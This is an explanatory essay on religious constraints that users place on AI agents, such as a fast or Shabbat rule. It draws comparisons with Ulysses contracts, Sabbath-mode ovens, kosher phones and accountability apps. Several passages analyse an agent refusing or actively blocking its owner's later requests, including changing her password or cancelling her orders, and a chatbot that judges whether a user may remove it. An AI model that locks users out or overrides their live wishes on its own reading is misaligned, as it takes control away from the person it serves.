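# Religious rules set in advance for AI agents, and later requests to break them

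## Religious constraints on agents and the idea of a Ulysses contract

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user for long periods without supervision, often with access to the user's accounts so that it can buy things, answer messages or open files. Some religious users also give their agents rules to apply. A religious constraint is a rule of observance, such as a fast or a day of rest, that a user tells a device or an agent to apply to the user's own later conduct. A problem arises when the user asks the agent to drop the rule while it is still in effect.

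Suppose that on Thursday a user tells her agent not to order food during Friday's fast and not to open any work tools from Friday sunset to Saturday night. At 3 p.m. on Friday she asks it to order lunch, and on Saturday she asks for her email. Thursday's message is the earlier instruction, and the later two are requests to relent.

The user is invented, but people already use agents in similar ways. Greenberg, in *I let a kosher lobster run my Shabbat automations*, describes an Orthodox Jewish household that uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. An hour before candle lighting, scripts put the refrigerator into Sabbath mode, which stops ordinary acts, such as opening the door, from triggering forbidden electrical responses. The agent also answers questions and carries out explicit commands. Greenberg mentions no rule for a command that arrives on Saturday, presumably because nobody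 in the house would send one. An instruction given on Thursday can easily last until then. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files on the user's own disk, according to the United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, and a message or a scheduled job can activate the agent at any hour.

### What a Sabbath, a fast and a vow are

Shabbat, the Jewish Sabbath, is a weekly holy day of rest that runs from before sundown on Friday to nightfall on Saturday. Nevins (2012) applies two tests to any act on that day in *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat*, a ruling that the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved by 17 votes to 2. The first is whether the act is *melakhah*, the transformative labour that the Torah forbids. The second is whether it undermines *shvut*, the positive duty to rest. An act can pass the first test and fail the second,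 so a Jew might avoid reading work email on Shabbat even if some device made the reading technically permissible.

Nevins concedes that Jewish practice is now voluntary for most Jews, and he asks why people cannot rest when and how they like. He answers that Shabbat, unlike a vacation, is communal and sacred. The Bible gives two reasons for it. In Exodus the day recalls that God rested after creating the world, and in Deuteronomy it recalls that God freed Israel from slavery. Medieval commentators disagreed over how the two reasons fit together. Abraham ibn Ezra reported the view that slaves cannot rest, so resting reminds Israelites who freed them, while Nachmanides held that the day points only to God's creative power. On either account, the person who rests acknowledges something God did. Exodus also calls the day a sign between God and Israel.

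It is harder to learn from a legal ruling what keeping the Sabbath feels like. In a comment on 99% Invisible's *Sabbath Mode*, a Sabbath-keeping reader described a weekly family meal without phones or screens, which the family had not missed in thirteen years, and wrote of being reminded "that I don't have to control everything".

A religious fast is a set period of going without food, and in many traditions without drink or sex, as an act of worship. Some fasts are shared by a whole community on the same date, and others are private. In Islam, the fast explicitly belongs to God. *Sahih al-Bukhari 7492*, a saying that Muslims attribute to God and transmit through Muhammad, reads "The Fast is for Me and I will give the reward for it", because the person fasting gives up food, drink and sexual desire for God's sake. Choukri, in *Fasting Is For Me*, reads the claim of ownership and the promise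 of reward as setting up a special relation between God and fasting.

The Catholic Church's *Code of Canon Law* defines a vow in canon 1191 as "a deliberate and free promise made to God about a possible and better good". The Hebrew Bible has the same idea in Numbers 30, which says that a man who vows to God "must carry out all that has crossed his lips" (Sefaria's translation). Vows differ from commanded fasts and Sabbaths because the person creates the duty by making the promise. As Catholic Treasury Network's *Vows* summarises Thomas Aquinas, a vow promises something the person was not obliged to do, and nobody has to make one, but whoever does must keep it. If the fast in the example is one that her religion sets for all its members, she was already bound to it before Thursday. If she chose it herself and promised it to God, she bound herself. If she only decided to skip lunch in a devout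 frame of mind, she may not have made a vow.

That last case is a resolution. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Vows* distinguishes a vow, which is a binding promise, from a resolution, which is a present intention to do something in future. A personal goal, which can include keeping a Sabbath, belongs with resolutions. Benquo, a writer on the forum LessWrong who grew up Jewish and thought the old rules silly, came to defend something like the traditional Sabbath as a way to protect leisure that a technological society would otherwise destroy. Someone who keeps the Sabbath for that reason and needs a Saturday for work can weigh the leisure against the work without answering to anyone, but a believer who regards the day as God's must also answer to God.

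"Owed" is in one respect an odd word, since God loses nothing when someone breaks a vow. Aquinas, in the same summary, says that the whole benefit of a vow goes to the person who makes it. The believer owes something closer to loyalty than to money. The United States bishops' edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* describes keeping one's promises to God as a sign of respect for his majesty and of love for him.

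None of this binds the agent, because under Canon 1193 a vow obliges only the person who makes it. An agent that orders lunch breaks no fast of its own. The user owes her fast to God, while the agent has a separate commitment to the user. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a paper on AI agents in group chats, draws on an older theory of commitments among software agents, in which the creditor (the party to whom a commitment is owed) or else the governing context can release the agent. Under this theory, the user could release the agent, but she would still owe God her fast. Whether she could have given up, on Thursday, the power to release the agent is disputed.

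### The Ulysses contract

The term "Ulysses contract" comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. In the translation reproduced in LibreTexts' *Book XII*, the enchantress Circe warns him of the heap of bones around the Sirens and tells him to stop his men's ears with wax. She says he may listen himself if the men first tie him to the mast. Ulysses could have used the wax too and needed no restraint, but he wanted to hear the song, so he had to be tied up.

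In the version on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him so tightly that he cannot break away, and to bind him "more tightly still" if he begs them to free him. He stops the men's ears with wax, and they tie him hand and foot. The Sirens promise him knowledge as well as pleasure, and he longs to hear more. Since the men cannot hear him, he frowns to signal that they should free him. They row faster, and two of them, Eurylochus and Perimedes, add stronger ropes. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

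In the story, the wax in the crew's ears keeps them from hearing both the Sirens and any argument Ulysses might make for releasing him. An AI agent has no such protection, because it reads the whole request to break a rule, including the reasons.

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person asks others in advance to hold them to a choice even if they later object. Psychiatry took up the idea first. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, advocates have promoted such arrangements since the 1970s for people with severe episodic mental illness, usually because those people had suffered when treatment came too late. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes a form in which a patient agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, a member of the treatment team also signs, and the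 patient cannot revoke the document in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

Any such contract has five parts: a person who imposes the restraint, someone or something that enforces it, a trigger that starts it, a duration, and a way out.

| Part | Ulysses | A psychiatric directive | The user and her agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who binds | Ulysses, before the island | The patient, before the crisis | The user, on Thursday |
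| Enforcer | His crew | The treatment team | The agent |
| Trigger | The ship nears the Sirens | The crisis that the directive describes | The start of the fast; sunset on Friday |
| Duration | Until the ship is out of earshot | While those circumstances last | Until the fast ends; until Saturday night |
| Exit | The crew unties him afterwards; begging brings more rope | No revocation during the crisis | Not stated |

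Ulysses told his crew what to do if he begged, but the user only told her agent what not to do on Friday and Saturday, without saying what should happen if she asked for it anyway. She may have meant "hold me to this whatever I say", or equally "don't order anything by accident", as one might tell an assistant to skip the usual Friday groceries. Her instruction is a religious constraint on either reading, but only the first would make it a Ulysses contract.

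The psychiatric comparison also has a limit. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* gives two definitions of a Ulysses contract. Claire Henderson and colleagues define it as a request for care during a future period of incapacity, even over the person's objection. Ryan Spellecy's definition is wider and covers anyone who suspects that they will not be *willing or able* to follow a course of treatment later. A woman who is hungry at 3 p.m. on a fast day fits the wider definition if fasting replaces treatment, but not the narrower one, because ordinary fasting hunger does not take away the capacity to decide.

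Other writers on medical ethics are split on the same point. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects the contract for people who receive animal organs, because these patients expect no episode of impaired judgement that would justify binding themselves. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, by contrast, describes contracts that doctors would usually carry out when the patient is most likely legally competent, for instance when a drug user gives in to a craving. Wanting to break a fast looks more like the craving than like a manic episode, though a craving for lunch is milder than addiction.

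### Rest, withheld help and active blocking

A user who says "keep Shabbat" to an agent might want any of three things from it, and Thursday's wording does not settle which.

She might want the agent to rest too, so that no work goes on in her name while she is away from it. Jewish law doesn't obviously require this. Nevins writes that Shabbat law covers the work animals a Jew owns, but not appliances left to run on their own. In Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* (2026), he recalls that farmers in the Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law, set up irrigation channels before Shabbat began. The reasons to pause an agent anyway concern the character of the day. *Can I Let My AI Agent Run on Shabbat*, on the Orthodox site Chabad.org, cites a Talmudic dispute over a water mill loaded with wheat on Friday, which Rava forbade because its noise detracted from the honour of Shabbat and Rav Yosef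 allowed. An agent makes no noise, but the article raises doubt about whether the day stays holy if an agent is visibly conducting its owner's business, and it recommends asking a rabbi. A columnist in J. Weekly, an observant Jew whose agent clipped news stories seven days a week, could not work out whether he should have paused it. *Shabbat.md*, a settings file for coding agents on Product Hunt, is described by its makers as a contract that covers when the agent "must rest alongside you".

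Or she might want the agent to withhold help. It could still file her receipts on Saturday, but it would decline if she asked it to order lunch on Friday or open her inbox on Saturday. That is the most natural reading of "place no food orders" and "open no work tools". She could still order from a delivery app herself, so the refusal only adds some inconvenience and perhaps a reminder.

Or she might want the agent to block her. With access to her accounts, it could sign her out of her work email on Friday evening, change the password, or cancel a meal she ordered herself. Of these arrangements, this is the closest to tying Ulysses to the mast. It is also the only one in which the agent's refusal can leave her with no way to do what she now wants, so misunderstanding her wishes would be far more serious. She did not clearly ask for this on Thursday.

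### Four readings of a request to relent

"Please order lunch" is a short sentence, and at least four different situations could lie behind it or behind Saturday's request for email.

- A lapse is a wish to break a rule that the person still accepts and will probably accept again soon: she is hungry at 3 p.m., wants a sandwich, and by evening will wish she had held out.
- An exemption is a case in which the religion itself lifts or suspends the duty: she has become ill since the morning, and her tradition tells the sick to eat.
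- Circumstances not foreseen are facts that she did not have in mind when she gave the instruction: a neighbour has left a hungry six-year-old with her for the afternoon, and the lunch is for the child, who is not fasting.
- A change of belief means that she no longer accepts the religious reason for the rule: over some months she has stopped believing that God commanded a day of rest, and she asks for her email on Saturday as she would on a Tuesday.

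Ordering the child's lunch would go against the wording of Thursday's instruction, but it would not break the fast. The instruction covered all food orders because she was thinking of her own. Catholic law addresses a similar gap in sworn promises. Canon 1204 requires an oath to be interpreted strictly, according to the law and the intention of the person who swore it. An exemption is different because the duty itself no longer applies.

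The readings can overlap. She may feel faint and also simply want to eat, and hunger may lead her to voice for the first time a doubt about the fast that has been growing for a year. The fast does not forbid typing, so sending Friday's message breaks no rule. Saturday's message may be different, because Nevins notes that for many Sabbath observers, flicking an electrical switch already desecrates the day. If the user is one of them, sending the message is itself something her rule forbids or allows only under an exemption, whatever she asks for.

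## What Sabbath-mode appliances and Shabbat-keeping agents do

Opening an ordinary refrigerator switches on its bulb, which is a problem for someone who may not cause a light to come on. Many Orthodox Jews used to unscrew the bulb before Shabbat and put it back afterwards, according to *Electronic appliance and a sabbath mode therefor* (Moon and Smith, 1998), the patent on Sabbath mode that the American appliance maker Whirlpool received in September of that year. People also had to leave their ovens either on or off for the whole day. Later Sabbath-mode ovens use different buttons and timings from the patent's design but work in much the same way.

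### Inside a Sabbath-mode oven and refrigerator

Before Shabbat, the user starts an ordinary bake with no end time. The patent rules out timed baking because the oven would turn itself off and she would have to restart it by hand on Shabbat. She then holds down the "6" key for five seconds, and the display shows "SAb". From then on, the oven makes no sound, the timer and most other readouts are blank, and the interior light stays as it was when the mode began. The control system saves these settings in memory that survives a power cut.

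It also assigns a temperature to each number key, from 170°F for "1" to 450°F for "0", so the user can choose a new temperature without changing a display. Any keys she does not need stop working.

Opening the door needs more care, because it lets out heat and a thermostat would normally respond. In Moon and Smith's design, if the heating element is on when she opens the door, it turns off about five seconds later and stays off until about 30 seconds after she closes the door. An indicator shows when the element is on and pulses for about five seconds before a change, so she can choose when to open the door.

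Many ovens have a safety feature that turns them off automatically after 12 hours. STAR-K's *All About Sabbath Mode Appliances and Warming Drawers* (2024), a guide from a kosher certification agency, explains that Sabbath mode has to bypass this shut-off because most festival meals take place more than 12 hours after the festival begins. *Methods and apparatus for shabbos/yom tov appliance control* (Daum, Holmes and colleagues, 2003) describes one way to do this. The user presses the bake and broil keys together for three seconds and then presses the delay-start key, which cancels only the shut-off. If she holds the first two keys for four seconds instead, the sequence puts the oven into its full holiday mode. The oven manual excerpted in ManualsLib's *Sabbath Feature* describes one setting that keeps the 12-hour limit and another that removes it.

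Many models also put a delay between a key press and its effect. The controller that Daum and colleagues describe waits a random 25 to 35 seconds before acting on a new temperature, and waits again before displaying it. Samsung ovens wait 15 seconds.

Much of what Sabbath mode does in a refrigerator is stop the door from controlling other parts. According to STAR-K's *Sabbath Mode and Sabbath Compliant Appliances*, opening the door no longer affects lights, displays, alarms or fans, and the compressor, which does the cooling, cannot start straight away. Many manufacturers time the defrost cycle by how often and how long people open the door, so in Sabbath mode the cycle runs by the clock instead. The ice and cold-water dispensers stop working because they invariably rely on electric valves and motors.

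Leaving the mode is easy and doesn't require a password or another person's consent in any of these designs. On Moon and Smith's oven, the user holds the "6" key for another five seconds. On a Samsung oven, the user holds a pair of buttons for three seconds, and on a Samsung refrigerator, for five. On some refrigerator models, the user can also turn the mode off from a phone app. If the user doesn't turn it off, the refrigerator's mode ends automatically after 85 hours, which is longer than a two-day festival followed directly by Shabbat.

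### Indirect action and the dispute of 2008

STAR-K dates the invention to 1997, when Whirlpool asked the agency to help modify its ovens. But Whirlpool had filed its patent application in October 1996, based on a provisional application from December 1995. Whirlpool apparently already had the basic idea, and STAR-K helped make it acceptable under *halakhah*, Jewish religious law.

The delays matter because of a legal concept called *grama*, or indirect action. The Torah commands, "Do not perform *melakhah*" (the labour forbidden on Shabbat), and the Talmud infers that a person may not perform it but may sometimes cause it indirectly. An essay on Sefaria gives the classic examples. If a fire is spreading on Shabbat, a person may put barrels of water in its path, so that the heat bursts them and the water puts the fire out. In another case, someone ties up a victim in the desert at night,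 and the victim dies of heat the next day. The Talmud classes this as indirect killing because, as the medieval commentator Rashi explains, the sun that killed the victim was not there when the killer acted.

Engineers have built on the second case. The Zomet Institute in Israel makes a telephone in which lifting the receiver completes no circuit. The phone sends out a pulse about every ten seconds and connects only when a pulse detects that someone has lifted the receiver. The Israeli army has bought hundreds for essential calls that are not emergencies. This restriction matters because Moses Isserles, a leading sixteenth-century authority, allowed deliberate indirect action on Shabbat only to avoid a great loss. Without some such limit, people could do all their ordinary work through delays, leaving no meaningful Shabbat.

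Festivals are less strict than Shabbat, since Jewish law permits cooking on them. Moshe Heinemann, STAR-K's rabbinic administrator, ruled that on a festival a user could press the keys of a Sabbath-mode oven to change the temperature. The key press has no immediate effect. The oven checks its settings later, and the heating element responds after a gap of 15 to 25 seconds. Heinemann relied on another ruling by Isserles, which lets a person on a festival put a candle where the wind will later blow it out and doesn't mention great loss. A later commentary suggested that "perhaps" indirect action is generally allowed on festivals, and Heinemann read this as an endorsement.

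In June 2008 leading rabbis in Israel and North America issued a pronouncement against pressing the buttons. Yeshiva World News' *Preventing Transgression* published a translation and reported that Yisroel Belsky and Shmuel Fuerst, two prominent American rabbis, had also forbidden it publicly. Other opponents included Yosef Shalom Elyashiv and Moshe Shternbuch in Israel. Shternbuch worried about where the permission would end, since so many electronic devices can be made to work by delay. On Heinemann's reasoning, people could chat on a Zomet phone throughout a festival. Followers of Joseph Soloveitchik had a more basic objection, based on his view that the desert case does not fit electrical devices. The current is already running when the person acts, whereas in the desert case the sun had not yet risen.

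The Sefaria essay sides with the opponents and concludes that users should not rely on Heinemann's ruling. However, its footnotes cite the Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century authority, as seeming to permit indirect action on festivals without any great need, and note that the *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard legal commentary, appears to support Heinemann's reading. The leniency did not originate with him, though he may have been in the minority among living rabbis.

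In its reply that June (STAR-K, 2008), the agency told people who accepted the pronouncement to keep using Sabbath mode anyway, because on many models without it, opening the door immediately shuts off the heating elements. The dispute did not concern Shabbat itself. STAR-K's *Halachos of Using an Oven on Shabbos* forbids any temperature change on Shabbat, even in Sabbath mode, and admits that the feature's name has confused customers. The agency's 2024 guide suggests that, for cooking, "Yom Tov Mode" (festival mode) would be a better name.

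The delay in a Sabbath-mode oven separates the user's act from its result, so that she can have the result without having performed forbidden work. A phone app that makes people wait before opening social media does so to give them time to change their minds. An agent that waited 30 seconds before ordering lunch on a fast day would resemble the oven, but the delay would have no religious use, because the fast forbids eating the lunch however indirectly it arrives.

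### How weakly Sabbath mode binds

Sabbath mode resembles a Ulysses contract but lacks an enforcer. The user sets it on Friday and it restricts an appliance until Saturday night, so it has a person who imposes the restriction, a trigger and a duration. Moon and Smith also allow for an internal calendar that starts the mode every week without a new decision. But the user can end the mode on an oven by holding one key for five seconds, so it does not bind them to their earlier choice.

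Sabbath mode mostly solves a different problem from the one Ulysses had, which was fear of what he would want once he heard the Sirens. The owner of a Sabbath-mode oven wants to take out the stew for Friday dinner. Her religious law allows that but forbids lighting the bulb that would normally come on when she opens the door. The mode prevents this side effect without stopping her from taking out the stew. Moon and Smith describe the benefit as freedom to go on using the appliance "without fear of not complying with the custom".

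Although the mode stops the user from getting ice from the dispenser and disables most of the oven's keys, the aim is still to prevent accidents. Moon and Smith disable unneeded keys so that the user cannot change the mode by pressing one by mistake. McCormick and Uy's *Method and apparatus for sabbath compliance cooking process* describes a stricter oven, designed for the manufacturer Thermador, that disables every key except the one that turns the oven off. The user can still leave Sabbath mode with that key, because turning off all the active ovens ends it.

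STAR-K also recommends covering the controls for Shabbat, for instance with aluminium foil. This may stop someone who reaches for the dial out of habit, but not someone who has decided to turn the oven off.

An observant user stays in the mode on Saturday because the law she already accepts forbids holding down the "6" key. STAR-K warns that Sabbath mode gives no permission to turn an appliance on or off during Shabbat. If she stops accepting the law, she can leave the mode by holding the key for five seconds. Sabbath mode is therefore a soft lock, a restriction that the user can lift alone after a reminder, a delay or some effort. A hard lock is one that she cannot lift alone before it expires. Nobody sells an oven with a hard lock, since an oven that its owner could not turn off for 25 hours would be dangerous. Some religious phone filters go further than Sabbath mode and give the power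 to unlock them to a key holder, another person such as a rabbi or a spouse.

### Whether an agent may work on Shabbat

Unlike an oven left on from Friday, which keeps doing one thing, an AI agent left running over Shabbat can begin new tasks, spend money and write to people in its owner's name. Rabbis have mostly approached the question of whether this is allowed by looking at older machines.

In the Talmud's dispute over the noisy water mill, one common approach follows Rava's ban unless local custom differs, but allows people to rely on Rav Yosef's more lenient view when they would otherwise lose money. Contemporary rabbis have used the same reasoning against leaving a radio or dishwasher running into Shabbat.

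In the early twentieth century, some authorities forbade Jewish owners to leave vending machines running on Shabbat, because a sale that takes effect that day makes the owner a party to business. Others permitted it because the owner had set everything up beforehand and a non-Jewish customer started each purchase. The lenient view became the usual practice, and many rabbis extended it to online shops, provided that no human intervenes during Shabbat. Some disagreed because an online seller remains involved until the goods ship.

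Timers were harder to permit in one way, because they start something new during Shabbat, whereas the mill and the irrigation channel were already running when it began. Some authorities also feared that people would adjust their timers on Shabbat, or that neighbours would assume they had switched on the lights by hand. Timers are now so common that nobody assumes this, and most observant Jews use them. Agents might likewise become easier to permit as they become common. Some authorities still treat business differently from lamps and heating, which would count against an agent that negotiates contracts on Saturday morning.

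In Axios, Dani Pattiz, a Reform rabbinical student, says an agent may run on Shabbat because religious Jews already set up electrical devices in advance. The same article suggests that a Jew could still pause an agent just because its activity looks like a breach, much as Ashkenazi Jews traditionally avoid rice at Passover. Rice is not itself forbidden, but medieval rabbis worried that wheat might get mixed into it. J. reports that the rabbinic court of the Skverer Hasidim in New York went further in 2023 and banned all use of AI, so members of that community may not use an agent on weekdays either.

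The cases so far concern an agent that its owner leaves alone. Talking to the agent on Shabbat is more relevant to a request to break a rule. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, asks whether Jews are liable for Sabbath labour that machines do on their behalf. The Conservative movement's law committee approved his ruling by 18 votes to none. Pamela Barmash, a rabbi who voted for it, summarises part of his reasoning in *Concurrence to Rabbi Daniel Nevins* (Barmash, 2019). A person might say "Please make me a cup of coffee" to a machine, or might only remark that it would be good to have one. Nevins argues that hinting would technically avoid a violation but would still substantially infringe on Shabbat. He leaves some room for using such machines to protect human dignity, for example in caring for the ill.

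The coffee example matters more now than it did in 2019, because language models are good at taking hints. Suppose the user has a voice-controlled agent and wonders aloud on Saturday whether her boss has replied. A helpful agent might read out the email, and she would then have broken her own rule without asking the agent to relax it. An agent meant to withhold work email on Shabbat has to treat a hint the same way as a request.

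Barmash prefers to start from Deuteronomy, where servants must rest as their masters do. Jews nevertheless came to rely on non-Jews for some work on Shabbat, and rabbis developed detailed rules about when this was allowed. She proposes using those rules to think about AI, so that people can observe and benefit from the day's rest. Her short opinion does not set out the guidelines for AI itself.

### What happens to a request on Saturday

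Greenberg, who runs his household appliances through OpenClaw, at first tried letting the language model decide when to switch the refrigerator into Sabbath mode. He now calls that a bad idea, because a model can reason wrongly about an unusual date, and uses fixed scripts instead. Every Friday morning, one script looks up the Shabbat times for his city in an online Jewish calendar and queues a job to turn the mode on and another to turn it off. A second script handles festivals. If a festival starts just as Shabbat ends, it deletes the queued "off" job so that the refrigerator doesn't leave Sabbath mode and re-enter it a moment later. The scripts would keep running even if he uninstalled OpenClaw.

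Since the agent carries out explicit commands, it would presumably obey if someone told it on Saturday afternoon to take the refrigerator out of Sabbath mode. The script queues only one "on" job for each Shabbat, so nothing would turn the mode back on until the next scheduled job. The agent would obey trivial commands as well as urgent ones, which is convenient in an emergency but leaves the family responsible for keeping Shabbat themselves.

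SHABBAT.md is a text file that a programmer places at the root of a code repository. According to Product Hunt, it declares what a coding agent may do while its owner is "unavailable to supervise". The description gives no rule for an owner who returns on Saturday and asks for a bug fix. The result would depend on the agent, which might treat the file as a standing order and refuse, or treat the live message as the newer instruction and do the work. The same uncertainty would apply to an urgent request, such as fixing a fault that charges customers twice. The owner can also delete the file. A rule that the agent must rest does not in itself place a religious constraint on the owner, but it does if she means the agent to refuse her as well.

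In a stricter design, an ordinary program would check the time before passing messages to the language model. From candle lighting on Friday, it would hold them in a file until Shabbat ended. This comes closest to the wax in the ears of Ulysses' crew. The user could not persuade the agent at 3 p.m. on Saturday, because it would not receive her argument until that evening. She could still shut the program down unless someone else controlled the computer it runs on.

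A program that reads no messages cannot distinguish a request for work email from a report of chest pains, which matters because Jewish law puts danger to life above Shabbat. An automatic reply could state that the agent is offline and direct the user to the emergency services. Sabbath-mode appliances try to avoid this kind of electrical response to something a person does on Shabbat, but a needless text message matters little compared with a missed emergency. Letting a program scan for words such as "ambulance" would help a little, but it would miss anyone who described the symptoms in other words.

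If the agent opens its stored messages after nightfall, at 8 p.m., and carries them out in order, it may send her boss an angry reply that she dictated in a weak moment at three, so her lapse would only have been delayed. It would be safer for the agent to show her the stored messages and ask which ones she still wants carried out.

The design also suits Shabbat much better than a fast. Many observant Jews do not use computers on Shabbat at all, so an agent that ignores messages doesn't inconvenience them on a normal Saturday. On a fast day, an agent that stored every message until the fast ended would also ignore a user's requests to move a meeting or find a train, although her rule concerned only food.

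If a user counts messaging as a breach of Shabbat, a message on Saturday suggests a lapse, an emergency or a change of belief. There are also more ordinary explanations. Greenberg's script takes its times from a single city. If he flew from Tel Aviv to New York and wrote to the agent at 1 p.m. on Friday, it would be 8 p.m. in Tel Aviv, and an agent using Tel Aviv time would treat his message as a breach several hours before Shabbat began in New York. A guest who does not keep Shabbat might be using the family account. Or the user may follow a more permissive practice, under which she avoids work on Shabbat but still sends messages. An agent can check the time zone itself, but the user would have to tell it about guests and her own practice, preferably before Shabbat.

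## Religious phone filters, accountability software and prayer locks

Unlike a Sabbath-mode oven, many religious tools for phones and computers give another party some or all of the power to unlock them. That party may be a committee of rabbis, a friend or, in one recent product, a chatbot.

### Kosher phones

Many rabbis of the haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, accept filtered internet on a home computer but oppose smartphones. In Israel they organised the Rabbinical Committee for Communications, which worked with the three main mobile carriers to create a phone without messaging, video, radio or internet, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*. The committee decides which numbers a kosher line cannot call, and the subscriber cannot change the list. If the subscriber moves the SIM card to another phone, the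 card locks and the subscriber needs a new one, as Cellular Israel's *All About Kosher Numbers* explains. Some kosher smartphones followed, and The Forward's *Kosher Smart Phone Arrives as Ultra-Orthodox Tech Taboo Shifts* describes an early one that offered only vetted apps and could not make calls, apparently so that people would use it only for work.

A subscriber who wants to leave the kosher phone system can easily buy an ordinary smartphone, but giving up her number is harder. The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines* points out that kosher numbers have recognisable digits after the carrier's prefix, so a call from any other line shows that the caller has no supervised phone. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court snuffs out hope for tech-savvy haredim*, a hostile 2022 opinion piece, claims that haredi schools turn away the children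 of people with other numbers and that their marriage prospects suffer. It also puts the share of adult haredim in Israel who use kosher phones at 84%.

In 2021 Israel's communications ministry proposed letting adults keep their kosher phone numbers when they switched to a smartphone, so callers would not have known about the switch. Haredi leaders called this "a more serious threat than the Holocaust", according to Black (2022) in *Haredi Society and the Internet*. Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann (2025), in *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, read 1,905 posts on a haredi forum and found that members of the community also saw the numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power. The High Court suspended the reform in 2022. The Jerusalem Post reported that parliament passed a law in 2024 requiring people to give up their number if they switch from a kosher phone to another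 kind, and that kosher phones had about 600,000 users.

The committee can also block much more than a subscriber had in mind. In early 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that kosher lines could not reach a suicide-prevention hotline, the Child Welfare Council and many other services. One carrier, Rami Levy, replied that subscribers had signed agreements letting the committee block numbers at its discretion. In an older dispute over helplines for sexual assault victims, a lawyer told Ynetnews that nobody could appeal against the committee's decisions (*'Kosher' phones blocking sex abuse helplines*). Even if the contract allows it, someone who signs up to avoid the internet has not obviously agreed to lose access to a suicide hotline.

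For a long time a subscriber could not easily choose a different key holder either. The haredi news site Babli (2026) reports that about ten Sephardi rabbis tried to found a rival committee in 2020 but failed because users could not transfer their numbers. A rival SIM company started around 2022, but in September 2026 it accepted the original committee's certification while keeping its own filters.

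Many people may own a second phone. At a hearing in August 2026, Yitzhak Amit, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, said that a considerable share of haredim have one kosher phone for show and one "real" one. Ynet (2026) reported that he later apologised for the offence but maintained that the practice had come up in court cases about kosher numbers. He gave no figure, but if he is right, some of the 84% who have a kosher phone also use a smartphone in private.

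### Accountability software

The usual Christian approach, especially among American evangelicals, is to let users browse freely but have software report their activity to someone they know. Covenant Eyes, founded in 2000, is named after a verse in Job about making a covenant with one's eyes. Its software takes at least one screenshot a minute and looks for pornography, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Use of App to Monitor Accused People and Their Families Raises Concerns* (2023), which draws on reporting by *Wired*. It then sends data to an "ally", usually a friend or spouse. The user normally makes the rule and chooses the ally. Accountable2You works in much the same way. Canopy, which grew out of an Israeli filter called Netspark, blocks explicit content and requires an ally to approve any loosening of the filter.

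These products differ most in how a user gets out:

| Product | What the user must do | How long it takes | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable2You | Choose "uninstall" and type a short reason | Seconds on Windows, a few more steps on an iPhone | Her partners, by email |
| Covenant Eyes on a phone | Delete the app | Seconds | Her ally on Android; on an iPhone, the company cannot detect it |
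| Covenant Eyes on a computer | Get an uninstall code | Immediate if she has permission; otherwise up to the account's administrator | Her ally |
| Canopy with a human partner | Ask the partner to approve the removal | Up to the partner | The partner |
| Canopy with "AI Ally" | Persuade the chatbot | The length of the conversation | Nobody else |

Covenant Eyes can be a soft lock or a hard one, depending on who administers the account. An administrator can take away a member's permission to uninstall the software but can never take it from another administrator, according to Covenant Eyes' *How do I remove a member's Uninstall Permission?*. A woman who runs her own account can therefore always uninstall the software, but if her husband runs it, she may need his help. An institution can also hold the uninstall code, as at Moore College, a theological college where members have to request one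 from the helpdesk. Moore College's *How to uninstall Covenant Eyes* warns that anyone whose account expires before they remove the software may lose all internet access on the device.

Canopy gives the human partner even more power. In *How to Remove an Accountability Partner*, Canopy tells users that its staff cannot override or remove the partner, and it sets no deadline for the partner to reply. The page advises users to contact support if the partner never answers, but it is unclear what support could do.

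Of these products, AI Ally is the closest to the agent that withholds lunch. When a user asks for a looser filter, the chatbot asks what is going on, reminds her of the goals she set at the start and then decides. It also decides whether she can remove the chatbot, partly by judging whether removal fits "the goals you originally set". This test is reasonable for a lapse at 2 a.m. but poor for a change of belief, because a user who has come to reject her original goals would fail it however carefully she had thought about them. Canopy gives no separate procedure for users whose beliefs have changed.

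Human partners can run into the same confusion. Covenant Eyes' *What is a Victory Shield™ Uninstall Activity Event?* explains that the software reports every uninstall it detects to the user's ally as "concerning activity", so the ally gets the same alert whether the user has left her church or wants to watch pornography that evening. Accountable2You does give her a box for her reasons. In either case, leaving means a conversation with the ally, which might be a small matter with a close friend but a serious one with a pastor or a suspicious husband.

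Most of the evidence that the software works comes from people with a stake in it. The vendor Ever Accountable claims that 95% of its users see "immediate results". Canopy's *AI Ally* reports 200,000 adult users and cites a university study in which people reached goals more often after committing to someone, but the study was about goals in general, not Canopy. Dawn Hawkins, an anti-pornography campaigner, told Baptist Press in 2022, in a story carried by Biblical Recorder, that her organisation had heard from hundreds of people and that most had found accountability the best help. A founder of Covenant Eyes chaired the organisation's board. In *Christianity's dirty little secret* (Ross, 2026), one user credits Ever Accountable with freeing him from pornography after many failed attempts. He has since gone to work for the company. Steve Holladay, who founded a ministry for people with the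 same problem, says in the same article that many people find such software helpful, and that many of them also find ways around it.

### Apps that unlock after a prayer

Prayer locks are much weaker. The user picks distracting apps, and when she tries to open one, the lock first prompts her to pray or read scripture. FaithLocked lets her set the prayer times and how long the apps stay open afterwards. Prayer Lock generates a short prayer to match how she says she feels. Bible Mode's *Bible Lock* has her scan a printed Bible or reflect on a verse, which the developer says takes one or two minutes.

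The user of a prayer lock sets the rule herself and can override it without anyone else knowing. She can presumably also delete the app. Developers advertise better habits in their app listings but report no measured effect there on how much people pray or scroll. Experiments on ordinary app limits would not show whether requiring a prayer works better than a simple delay.

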